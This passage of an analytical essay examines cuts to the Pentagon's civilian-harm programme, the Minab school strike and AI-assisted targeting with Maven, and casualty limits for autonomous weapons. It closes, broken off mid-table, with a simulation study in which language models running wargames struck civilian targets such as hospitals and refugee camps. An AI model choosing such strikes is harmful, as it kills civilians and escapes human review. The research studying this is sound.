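At the start of 2025 the Pentagon had nearly 200 people working to prevent civilian deaths from American strikes and to investigate those that occurred. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut about nine in ten of them. By the Pentagon's own count, three American attacks in Yemen that April killed 153 civilians. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American missiles killed more than 150 people, most of them children, at a primary school in Minab. Anonymous officials say the administration had also lowered the level at which someone can approve lethal force. The lower approval level probably mattered little at Minab, because the military had listed the school as a military building. Casualty estimates leave out people inside a purely military target, so a general would have seen the same low number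 as a colonel.

### The programme of 2022

Lloyd Austin, Hegseth's predecessor, issued the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan in August 2022, a year after the drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), an instruction known as DoDI 3000.17, turned the plan into standing duties. Commands had to consider civilian harm at every step of planning and targeting, gather information on where civilians were and what civilian buildings were used for, assess reports of deaths, and keep the results. They also had to stay in touch with aid organisations, partly to get the current locations of protected sites.

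The instruction's policy statement contains no cutoff value and no rule about who approves a strike. The new staff worked on the facts behind the estimate, which had caused more trouble in Afghanistan than the approval level had. According to ProPublica (2026), the programme stationed people in the regional commands, where they tried to learn what life was like on the ground and sometimes acted as a "red team" that argued against a strike. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a training and research unit near Washington, supported them.

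The programme cost an estimated $80 million a year. The Pentagon put the cost of the Iran war at $33.4 billion by 29 June 2026, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026). On average, the war cost about as much every seven hours as the programme did in a year.

The department wrote that the instruction goes beyond the law of war as a matter of policy and should not be cited as evidence of what treaty or custom requires. But Congress had required the department by statute to have a policy on civilian casualties and to maintain the centre, so a defence secretary who wanted to abolish them needed Congress to change the law.

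### The cuts, and the advice against them

In early 2025 Hegseth asked the heads of eleven major commands whether to cut 65% of the programme's staff and keep it running, keep only a small office in Washington, or close it. ProPublica reports that he expected them to share his view that the work was "woke". Nine chose the 65% cut, the smallest offered. The other two, the commands for nuclear weapons and cyber operations, asked to keep the whole programme.

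Central Command wanted to keep all 16 of its staff and warned in a memo that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification". Commanders usually resist staff cuts, but these commanders were giving a new boss advice he did not want, and Central Command's argument was about hitting the right targets. The Joint Staff also supported the programme. The Army's acting secretary called it redundant and recommended that Congress repeal the law behind it.

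Hegseth overrode the commanders. By the time the Iran war began, according to ProPublica's sources, the programme was down to around two dozen people, some of them part-time. Central Command had one, after telling Washington it needed at least nine. Bloomberg's sources, in an article published by the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), said that fewer than 20 people remained overall and that Central Command had gone from ten to one. The two accounts may have counted different posts, but both show a similar scale of loss. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reported that the Civilian Protection Center fell from 40 staff to nine during 2025 and still had nine in July 2026.

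The Pentagon's inspector general reviewed the programme in a report published in May 2026. Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reports that officials had stopped holding meetings, lost or reassigned staff and halted some funding before any formal decision on the programme's future. The inspector general warned that the department "may not comply" with its own instruction, which federal law requires it to have. Al Jazeera's *تقرير داخلي للبنتاغون*, an Arabic summary of The Intercept's coverage, adds that 133 actions under the plan's 11 objectives were unfinished at the end of 2025, the department's target date for completing them all. The department had also stopped paying for a data platform for tracking civilian harm.

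Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress that some of this disruption came from a reorganisation, not from an attempt to scrap the programme. That is hard to reconcile with the department's request in May 2025 that Congress repeal the law requiring the centre. Wes Bryant, the centre's chief of civilian harm assessments until the department pushed him out, thought the inspector general had been too lenient. Bryant has a grievance, but he does not condemn every strike. A retired master sergeant, he defended the American strike cells in Syria against most of the accusations in the New York Times.

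The programme may partly return. In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, proposed to Hegseth that it restart with 70 full-time staff. The regional commands would rebuild their teams, and the centre would move from the Army to the Joint Staff. The plan would restore about 35% of the original staff, roughly what nine commanders had chosen a year earlier as the least bad option. Several officials told ProPublica that the commanders backed it. ProPublica reported that the revival could come soon, but not that Hegseth had ordered it. Three months after Colby's memo, the centre's staffing had not changed.

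### Approval authority

The reported change in who may approve a strike is much harder to pin down than the staff cuts. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), which ProPublica published ten days into the Iran war, reported that the administration had lowered the authorization level for lethal force and broadened the categories of target. It cited more than a dozen current and former national security personnel, so something probably changed. But the article's summary of the claim gives no order, rank or number, so it doesn't show whether a colonel may now approve strikes that once needed a general, or how many expected deaths that officer may accept.

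Secrecy is one likely reason. An operation's orders can delegate approval of strikes above the cutoff, so Hegseth or the President could move the decision down in a classified order for Yemen or Iran without changing any public document. Hegseth's speeches are consistent with such a change. He told hundreds of generals and admirals that there would be "no more politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement", and a force's casualty limits and approval levels are part of those rules. The speech is evidence that he wanted looser rules, but not that he signed an order loosening them.

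The broader target categories could matter as much as the rank of the approver. If new rules treat more kinds of people as lawful targets, planners no longer count them among the expected civilian deaths. The estimate for the same strike then falls, and a more junior officer may be able to approve it even if the cutoff hasn't changed.

### Ras Isa and Saada

The first large campaign under Hegseth was a seven-week air war in the spring of 2025 against the Houthis, the Iranian-backed group that controls much of northern Yemen. American forces carried out more than 1,000 strikes. The Pentagon acknowledged civilian deaths in three attacks in its annual casualty report, sent to Congress on 10 August 2026, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) and Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026).

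| Date in 2025 | Place | Civilians killed | Civilians wounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April | A home in Sanaa, the capital | 5 | 25 |
| 17 April | Ras Isa port | 80 | 171 |
| 28 April | A detention centre for migrants in Saada | 68 | 47 |
| Total | | 153 | 243 |

Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) estimates that the campaign killed at least 224 civilians in at least 30 incidents, nearly as many as the previous 20 years of American strikes in Yemen. Most of the gap between the Airwars and Pentagon totals probably comes from incidents the Pentagon has not accepted, since the two counts are close where both exist. Airwars found at least 84 dead at Ras Isa, and its original figure of three or four for Sanaa was lower than the Pentagon's. Airwars had referred all three accepted incidents to the military. According to Human Rights Watch, the Pentagon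 was still investigating 18 others, three of them in Somalia.

The accepted totals were counted after the attacks and don't show what staff had predicted. In Sanaa the target was the home of a sheikh who may have belonged to the Houthis, and the dead included at least three of his children. If analysts treated the building as a family home, the ordinary density tables would have given an estimate of several people, and five deaths may have been close to what they expected.

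Most of the people killed at Ras Isa were port workers, and anyone planning a series of strikes on a working port knows that people work there. Humanitarian aid also came in through the port, so analysts should have treated it as dual-use and counted the people in it. To get an estimate of zero, staff would have had to think the port was empty or class its workers as Houthi personnel. They more likely predicted some deaths, and a commander accepted them. The prediction may still have been far too low, because Ras Isa is an oil port and the method leaves out explosions of fuel at the target.

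The Saada strike looks more like a mistake about what the building was. Sixty-eight deaths are more than twice the number of expected civilian deaths that required Donald Rumsfeld's approval in 2003, and it is hard to think of a military advantage that would have justified killing 68 detained migrants. If the planners thought the building was a Houthi base, their estimate would have left out the detainees.

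Human Rights Watch wants both attacks investigated as possible war crimes. Investigators would first need the estimates of civilian deaths made before each strike. A commander who knowingly accepted 80 deaths would have to show a very large military advantage. If his staff had told him to expect none, investigators would ask who checked the target and how.

### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the two-storey building and its grounds. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Allam reports that Iranian health officials counted more than 165 dead and nearly 100 wounded. *House Republicans quash effort to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth* (The Korea Times, 2026) puts the death toll at up to 168.

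Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation and spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. Years before the war, American intelligence had correctly identified the site as a military compound. Builders later added walls and entrances that separated the school from the base, apparently by 2017, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 shows bright walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes and noted them in a system that was not connected to the main database used for targeting. In February 2026 that database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

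The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites an earlier New York Times report that targeting officials had used satellite imagery about seven years old, which did not show the school. Imagery that old would be far outside the 90-day limit in the 2015 method. The two accounts don't quite agree, because a picture from 2019 should have shown the football pitch. The imagery may have been older than the Times's sources thought, or someone may have looked at it and missed what it showed.

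The school was a planned target. Central Command wanted to cripple the Revolutionary Guard's navy before Iran could respond, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. It passed through the usual stages, which traditionally involve analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. But the administration had demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials said this had shortened the time for finalising targets. As at Hawija, several people could approve the strike without making it safer, because they relied on the same wrong information.

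The casualty estimate could not have exposed the error, because the worksheet has no line for people inside a purely military target. Suppose, with invented figures, that the school had 10,000 square feet of floor and held 14 people per 1,000 square feet during lessons, and that houses nearby added two more people to the estimate. The same strike then has these estimates:

| How the database lists the building | Daytime estimate | Night estimate |
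|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary Guard facility | 2 | 2 |
| Military facility that also houses a school | 10 × 14 × 1.0 + 2 = 142 | 2 |

With a cutoff of ten, the local commander could strike at any hour under the first listing. Under the second, he would have to strike at night, when the classrooms are empty, or send the decision far up the chain of command. A correct listing, as a school and nothing else, would have put the building on the no-strike list. The usual ways of lowering an estimate would not have helped the children, because a smaller warhead or a delayed fuze spares the neighbours by keeping more of the blast inside the target, which was the school.

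The wrong listing also distorted the other side of the proportionality test, as it had in Kabul. The commander weighed a Revolutionary Guard facility against perhaps a handful of civilian deaths, and an officer of almost any rank would have approved the strike on that information. Lowering the approval level could have mattered only if a more senior officer would have asked when anyone had last checked the building.

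### Whether the missing staff would have caught it

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said nobody from the civilian harm teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike. They blamed the cuts and a decision to keep the teams out of planning and operations. Such reviews were never mandatory but had become routine.

The argument that a review would have saved the school is strong. Part of the reviewers' job was to map the civilian surroundings of a target, and the evidence was in pictures that anyone could buy. Central Command had predicted that cutting the reviewers' jobs would lead to misidentified targets.

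It is also uncertain whether a full team would have caught the error. The database entry had been wrong for years, including the whole time the programme was at full strength. Sixteen people could not have looked closely at every target on a list of more than 1,000 in the last days before a war. If each review took two hours, the team would have needed about 12 ten-hour working days, and one person would have needed about 200. A full team with early access to the list would therefore have had a fair chance of finding the school, while the one remaining staff member had almost none. Bloomberg's sources thought it unclear whether a review would have been enough.

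### What AI did and did not do

Central Command plans its strikes with the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. Maven combines more than 150 sources of data and uses AI to help staff choose targets and coordinate operations. People involved in the internal investigation told Bloomberg that work on target lists took staff minutes in preparation for the attack on Iran, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. They also said that some personnel expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and that nobody knew why.

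A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. Going by the public evidence, the company is right that the error began elsewhere, because the wrong listing was in the military's database before anyone fed it into Maven.

Since the strike, Palantir has added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag contradictions, according to a person familiar with the work, who said the functions had already caught some anomalies. If so, software could have made the missing check before the war, but nobody had asked for such a function or built one. The new functions may also make staff more inclined to assume that the software has checked everything.

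Headlines that blame AI for choosing the school go beyond the evidence. Bloomberg reports that staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets and that it "ultimately emerged" as a first-day recommendation. Software may have ranked it highly, or officers may have picked it from a screen. Staff working by hand might also have missed the playground, since American planners made the same kind of mistake in earlier wars without Maven. Criticism of the speed is better supported. Maven let a small staff prepare a very long target list in a very short time, and Hegseth had removed most of the people whose job was to check it for civilians.

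Turse reports, from an unreleased Pentagon document, that the Civilian Protection Center was also developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments of civilian harm after strikes, while it cut its staff and scrapped a database of civilian harm records. The assistant could help nine people sort through reports from several wars. But testing its accuracy requires comparing its conclusions with well-documented past cases, and the database would have been an obvious source of those. There is no public evidence of how accurate the tool is or whether commanders use it. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents, including Minab.

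### Inquiries into Minab

The American government has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike on the Minab school. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame, and in July 2026 he told Fox News that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* notes that weapons analysts had identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran doesn't have.

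In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. It examined the Minab strike and another the same day at Lamerd, where a weapon scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes and killed 22 people, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission concluded that the Americans had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". A White House spokeswoman replied that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

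The mission was right to concentrate on verification, because with an estimate near zero the strike would pass the proportionality test on paper. But the law also covers what a commander should have known, and on that point the commercial images and the analyst's 2019 note count against Central Command. The mission did not have the Pentagon's internal file, however, and "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

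Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, which fired the missiles, ordered the Pentagon's own investigation. It began in March, and by September officials said it had been all but complete for several months. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that the military had also delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that in October Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon personnel they planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing.

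The House of Representatives' draft defence bill would make the Pentagon hand over the report within 30 days of completing it, but the Pentagon would decide when it is complete. On 10 November the House voted 211 to 204 to send a resolution to impeach Hegseth to a committee, effectively killing it. CBS News' *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution* reported that the charges included ignoring laws meant to limit civilian casualties. Hegseth called them partisan disagreements over policy. More than 70 Democrats had written to him in October about civilian deaths in Iran. Their party takes control of both chambers in January 2027 and will then be able to subpoena the report.

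## Autonomous weapons with a casualty limit written into software

At Minab, software helped staff draw up the target list, but people decided to launch the missiles. With an autonomous weapon, nobody makes that decision for each target. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, quotes the Pentagon's definition, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input. The American Aegis and Patriot systems have long been able to shoot down incoming missiles this way, while a human watches and can intervene. But if a similar weapon were used against tanks or gunmen in a town, no analyst would fill in a worksheet before each shot and no colonel would compare the result with his cutoff value, so the casualty limit would have to be part of the software.

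Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, published a design in 2009 for software that would hold an autonomous weapon to a casualty limit. Michael Schmitt, a law professor, argued in 2013 that commanders could set a casualty limit in advance for each type of target.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin named his software the "ethical governor" after the device that kept Watt's steam engines within safe limits. It sits between the part of the robot that proposes to fire and the part that fires, and it can block the shot. Just Security describes it as one of four parts of a larger design. Another part limits which actions the robot can propose, and another revises the rules after an engagement. The US Army's research office paid for the work.

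The governor takes in the proposed attack, the robot's sensor data, intelligence from the military network and a set of rules. The sensors classify each possible target, for example as a combatant, with a degree of certainty. Officers set the minimum certainty before the mission. Rules from the law of war stay in the software between missions, and changing them requires two people's permission. Officers load the rules of engagement for each mission.

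The software then works through these steps:

1. Check that somebody has authorised lethal force and assumed responsibility for it.
2. Check that the certainty about the target reaches the minimum.
3. Check the attack against every prohibition. A single violation blocks it.
4. Check that the rules of engagement require an attack on this kind of target. If they merely allow one, the robot holds its fire.
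5. Look for the least harmful way to attack, and hold fire if even that does too much harm for a target of this importance.

The fifth step begins with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. For each position from which the robot could release it, the software checks the prohibitions again and adds up the expected casualties and damage to buildings. It keeps the position with the lowest total. If that total is too high for the target's importance, the software tries a less effective weapon and searches again. If no weapon passes, the robot does not fire. Arkin's team called the total "carnage". Unlike an American casualty estimate, it includes enemy and friendly casualties.

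Each target has an importance from 1 to 5, which determines how much harm the software accepts. The team made up these values for a demonstration:

| Importance of the target | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

Arkin's table resembles the matrix that the experts in Quebec described, except that every combination in the table is either permissible or forbidden, while officers using the matrix refer some combinations to a higher commander. When the governor blocks a shot, it notifies the operator and can request a new plan, but it does not pass the decision to a higher commander.

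### The convoy and the taxi

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound guided bombs. They set the drone to attack every enemy it identified, so only the governor could stop an attack. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral. It had identified them with enough certainty, and they were inside the area where it was allowed to strike. The governor blocked the attack without needing a casualty estimate, because a cemetery counts as cultural property.

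In another scenario the drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The mission's rules required attacks on convoys. The convoy's importance was 2, so only low collateral damage was acceptable. The team gave the weapons these invented properties against a convoy of two to four vehicles:

| Weapon | Chance of destroying the convoy | Radius of harm to civilians | Radius of damage to buildings |
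|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 1 foot | 0.5 feet |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 20 feet | 10 feet |
| 500-pound bomb | 90% | 2,000 feet | 500 feet |

The software considered the bomb first. It ruled out every release position that put the hospital within 500 feet of the explosion, because the rules forbid damage to hospitals. It also ruled out positions that would damage the apartment building, since that would be too much harm for a target of importance 2. It then found a position that would let the bomb hit the convoy without damaging either building. The people in the taxi might still die, but no release position removed that risk, and the software classed the harm as low. The governor allowed the drone to drop the bomb.

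A careful officer might have objected to the choice of the bomb. Because it passed the test, the software never evaluated the missiles. If each Hellfire has an independent 20% chance of success, firing all four gives a 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%, chance, and would almost certainly have spared the taxi if it was more than 20 feet away. The law requires an attacker to take feasible precautions in the choice of weapon, and a commander might well accept the lower odds for a fairly unimportant convoy. He might also have waited for the taxi to leave, but the software searched only over weapons and positions, not later attack times. Programmers could add both options to the search.

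The importance assigned to the convoy mattered more than these calculations. If every release position for the bomb had damaged the apartment building, the software would have moved on to the missiles at an importance of 2, but at 5 it could have bombed a target beside occupied flats. The software cannot check whether the assigned number is right. Arkin's team described the importance of targets in this area as "relatively low" in one passage and "moderate" in another.

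The governor also depends on the target being identified correctly. Arkin acknowledged that this was a major assumption, but he believed machines would eventually be able to identify targets reliably in war. If a family car were classified as a car bomb, or a school listed as a naval base, the governor would still do its calculation and fire. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics who doubt machines can tell fighters from civilians misunderstand the legal rule and define autonomous weapons too broadly. Even if that is right about the law, the mistakes in Kabul and Minab came from bad information, and a machine would receive the same information.

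Armies exempt self-defence from much of the approval process because a soldier who hesitates may die. Arkin's best argument is that a robot can hold its fire and be destroyed, and he insisted that designers build it to put civilian lives above its own survival. Routledge, which sells his 2009 book, describes the first steps toward robots that behave more ethically than human soldiers as "within reach in the future". Robots barred from firing to protect themselves would have avoided some of the shootings at Afghan checkpoints. They would have made much less difference in Syria, where Americans mostly claimed to be defending partner militias.

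### Schmitt's preset limits

Schmitt was replying to Human Rights Watch's 2012 call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. In its report, the organisation argued that the proportionality test "requires more than a balancing of quantitative data" and that nobody could program a robot to make the necessary judgement.

He accepted part of this. He wrote that a machine could estimate civilian harm about as reliably as the existing American method, because that method already relies heavily on formulas. He thought machines were unlikely to be able to assess military advantage well any time soon, so he proposed that humans assess it beforehand. They would decide that destroying a tank generally justifies up to X civilian casualties and program the weapon with that number. Staff would adjust the number for the phase of the war and the area of operations. The software could then vary the number within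 limits, raising it for a concentration of tanks and changing it according to whether a tank was driving towards the front or away from it.

In an invented example, staff might set the limit at one expected death for a lone tank, two for each tank in a column advancing on friendly troops, and none for a tank in retreat. If the enemy army began to collapse, staff could lower the first two limits to zero. Schmitt wanted the starting number to be "very conservative", because the value of a target depends so much on the circumstances.

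He proposed a similar threshold for doubt about a target's identity, which operators would also adjust to the circumstances. The estimate would count anyone the weapon could not identify as a lawful target as a civilian. This resembles the presumption that NATO adopted in Afghanistan in 2011, and a machine might apply it more consistently than a tired officer would.

These limits depend on what the weapon is about to hit, so they are better designed than the value of ten that commanders could set for a block of Ramadi. But like the limit of thirty in Iraq, they apply to one attack at a time. Connected machines could easily keep a running total for a whole force, but neither Arkin's algorithm nor Schmitt's example includes one.

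### Can proportionality be computed?

Schmitt replied to Human Rights Watch that the law requires reasonable decisions, not perfection, from soldiers and machines. Both sides cite the Red Cross's commentary on Additional Protocol I, which calls proportionality a question of "common sense and good faith" for commanders. Schmitt concluded that a commander can exercise that good faith when setting the casualty threshold, whereas Human Rights Watch applied the phrase to a person's judgement about a particular attack.

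The machine in Schmitt's proposal only compares an estimate of civilian casualties with a limit set by a human, who has already weighed those casualties against the value of the target. The dispute is therefore about whether a judgement made in advance about a type of target is good enough. It probably is for a tank on open ground, because tanks are much alike and few civilians are near. Such a judgement is much less convincing for the man in the apartment block. One of the experts in Quebec saw no clear answer to a similar case even when the facts were known, and it would be harder to choose a sensible limit before anyone knew who the man was. In 2026 the UN's human rights office still doubted that machines could make the complex assessments the law requires, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

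Military advantage can also change faster than anyone updates the software. In Schmitt's example, destroying a command post is expected to kill five civilians, and the attack brings a much greater advantage early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat. If at dawn, when enemy tanks threaten a bridge, staff set a casualty limit for attacks on tanks, and the enemy captures the bridge at noon, a drone out of radio contact will still be using the dawn limit in the afternoon. Schmitt proposed letting humans adjust the limits and starting from a low number. A low number protects civilians from out-of-date limits, but it also makes the weapon pass up lawful targets. American officers complained bitterly about this when their cutoff was zero, and they would be tempted to raise a low limit.

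Kate Devitt, of the University of Queensland, argues that people deserve moral blame only if they understood the situation, could have intervened and were free to decide. A drone's operator may meet all three conditions at launch but none an hour later, when the drone picks a target. She fears that society will punish the operator anyway, as a "moral crumple zone" who absorbs the blame for a system that others designed.

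Schmitt replied that the machine's choice of target doesn't absolve anyone. An operator who launches a weapon where it is likely to cause excessive harm has broken the law, whatever the software does afterwards. Arkin described autonomy as delegating decisions to a machine that a human has programmed, and wrote that "at the highest level" a human is still in the loop, because the robot can use force only to support its mission. His governor will not let the robot fire unless somebody has assumed responsibility. He told the science writer Paul Hyman that a message would go to military lawyers for review afterwards, which he hoped would discourage soldiers from illegal attacks.

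These replies work well when an operator is reckless, but badly when everyone acted reasonably. Suppose an engineer slightly underestimated how many people live in a kind of building, an officer set a limit that suited last week's fighting, and an operator trusted both. Under Schmitt's test the operator is probably innocent, and a court seems unlikely to convict the other two. One sensible remedy, which Devitt takes from Miller, is for commanders to limit where the weapon may operate and how long it may stay active, so that what they knew at launch is still roughly true when it fires. This also reduces the problem of outdated casualty limits.

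By 2015, legal scholars had begun to move past the question of a total ban. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Proportionality* (Crootof, 2015) argued that the real issue was how best to regulate the use of these weapons. Scholars still disagree, and *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), a reply to critics who had found its author too optimistic about the technology, doubts that the two sides will ever agree.

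### What the Pentagon requires

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued it in November 2012, and the department updated it in January 2023. According to the Department of Defense, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before its development and again before its deployment, unless it is exempt. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) includes a flow chart to help staff work out whether a weapon needs this review. According to Breaking Defense, the main trigger is a high degree of autonomy combined with the potential to kill.

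Expected civilian harm does not determine which officials must approve an autonomous weapon. A drone whose software allows no civilian deaths would go to the same officials as an identical drone whose software allows thirty. Officials also review the weapon before anyone knows where it will be used, whereas a collateral damage estimate covers one attack on one place.

The directive addresses civilian harm as a failure to avoid. The 2012 edition, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, told developers to guard against "unintended engagements", which include collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. So if the rules of engagement contain a casualty limit, a weapon that exceeds it has malfunctioned. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that operators must be trained in what the weapon can and cannot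 do, and must have controls they can readily understand.

It is unclear how strictly the Pentagon applies the review. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet had to undergo it, which could mean that no project qualified or that officials had waived the requirement. Congress has since required the department to report any waiver within 30 days and explain the reason, according to AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

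The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons and ordered a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department had said little about how it applied the existing version. An April 2026 revision of the American targeting manual envisaged "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says the manual calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI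 does not select or strike targets on its own.

A review of weapons can miss the software that supplies their targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that a system that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon. Israel's Lavender rated people but did not fire weapons, yet its errors could still lead to deaths, as a faulty drone's could.

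### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus. Before their review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding.

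About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to the Greek site InfoCom. The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts have two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether to make it binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted the outcome and pointed out that 163 states at the General Assembly had called for negotiations a month earlier.

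The main proposals sort weapons by type. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. In their joint statement *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots likewise ask governments to ban some systems and regulate others. Neither proposal, as published, ties approval to the number of civilians an attack is expected to kill. A ban on targeting people would remove many of the hardest cases, including the man in the apartment block, but a weapon that targets only vehicles could still kill the people in a taxi.

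The experts' new mandate runs until late 2028. The Pentagon plans to have an Autonomous Warfare Command in initial operation by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command would bring the American military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, and its approved mission is to build cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers.

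## An AI-run military: would approval tiers keep humans in charge of killing?

Suppose a country builds a force in which AI systems find the targets, choose the weapons, estimate the civilian deaths and fly the drones. The machines strike on their own if the casualty estimate is 10 or lower. A general decides if it is from 11 to 50, and the defence minister decides if it is above 50. Arkin and Schmitt would have put a limit like this inside a single weapon, but here it covers a whole force, including the software that writes the plans.

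Some parts of an AI-run military already exist. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, lists eight American awards and security clearances from May 2024 to July 2025 that have brought, or probably will bring, large language models (the type of AI behind chatbots) into military planning. The Pentagon wants one of these programmes, Thunderforge, to draft operations plans and orders and to play out the alternatives in automated wargames. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) reports that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model inside the Maven system during the war with Iran, for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations. Officially, people still approve the strikes, but they do less of the work that comes before approval.

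### The case for tiers

Approval tiers look best when compared with having a human approve every strike. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. One officer spending ten minutes on each would have needed about 167 hours. Israeli officers reportedly dealt with a similar volume problem by spending 20 seconds on each name. With tiers, if only 20 of 1,000 strikes exceed the cutoff value, generals and their lawyers can spend an hour on each of those while the machines carry out the rest without waiting for approval.

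A tier is also explicit. An auditor can check the log to see whether a machine obeyed an order to refer every strike with an estimate above 10, whereas people can argue for years about whether it obeyed an order to avoid excessive harm. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, an essay from the research group Forethought, argues that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they write out their reasoning and automatically create records that other software can scan. The officer who ordered the strike at Baghuz left a log entry that called it self-defence. A well-designed machine could also keep the video it used, the estimate and every alternative it rejected.

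A president who knows nothing about fuzes can also choose a cutoff, such as zero for a counter-terrorism campaign or 20 for defence against an invasion, and voters can judge the choice if the number is public. If the cutoff is 10, software will refer every estimate of 11 to a general at any hour, while a tired analyst may find a reason to lower it to 10 rather than wake the general.

These advantages all depend on the estimate. In a human force, different people plan the strike, predict the deaths and fly the aircraft, and any of them can object, as some of the pilots who worked with Talon Anvil did. In the imagined force, the general hears about a strike only if the software predicts enough deaths.

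### What language models chose in simulated wars

Drinkall, of the Oxford Internet Institute, tested which targets language models pick when nobody reviews their choices. He set up a crisis between six invented nations that led to an air war. In each simulation, one model played all six nations for 14 turns. Each turn, a nation could take up to three actions from a list of 30, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes. He ran 90 simulations, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. Each model's runs were split evenly between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

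Fifteen of the 30 actions were strikes. Drinkall modelled his measure of harm on the American cutoff value. He gave each civilian or dual-use target a fixed number of expected civilian casualties, which he averaged from three real attacks of the same kind in the previous ten years:

| Type of target | Targets and assigned civilian casualties |
|---|---|
| Military | Airbase, naval vessel, weapons factory, command bunker, air defence site (no number) |
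| Dual-use | Bridge 5, telecom hub 6, power facility 10, port 19, railway station 30 |
| Civilian | Airport 64, refugee camp 86, religious gathering 100, hospital 210, residential city 221 |

All three models sometimes attacked purely civilian targets:

| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Average casualties per strike, turns 1–4 | Average casualties per strike, turns 10–14 |
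|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
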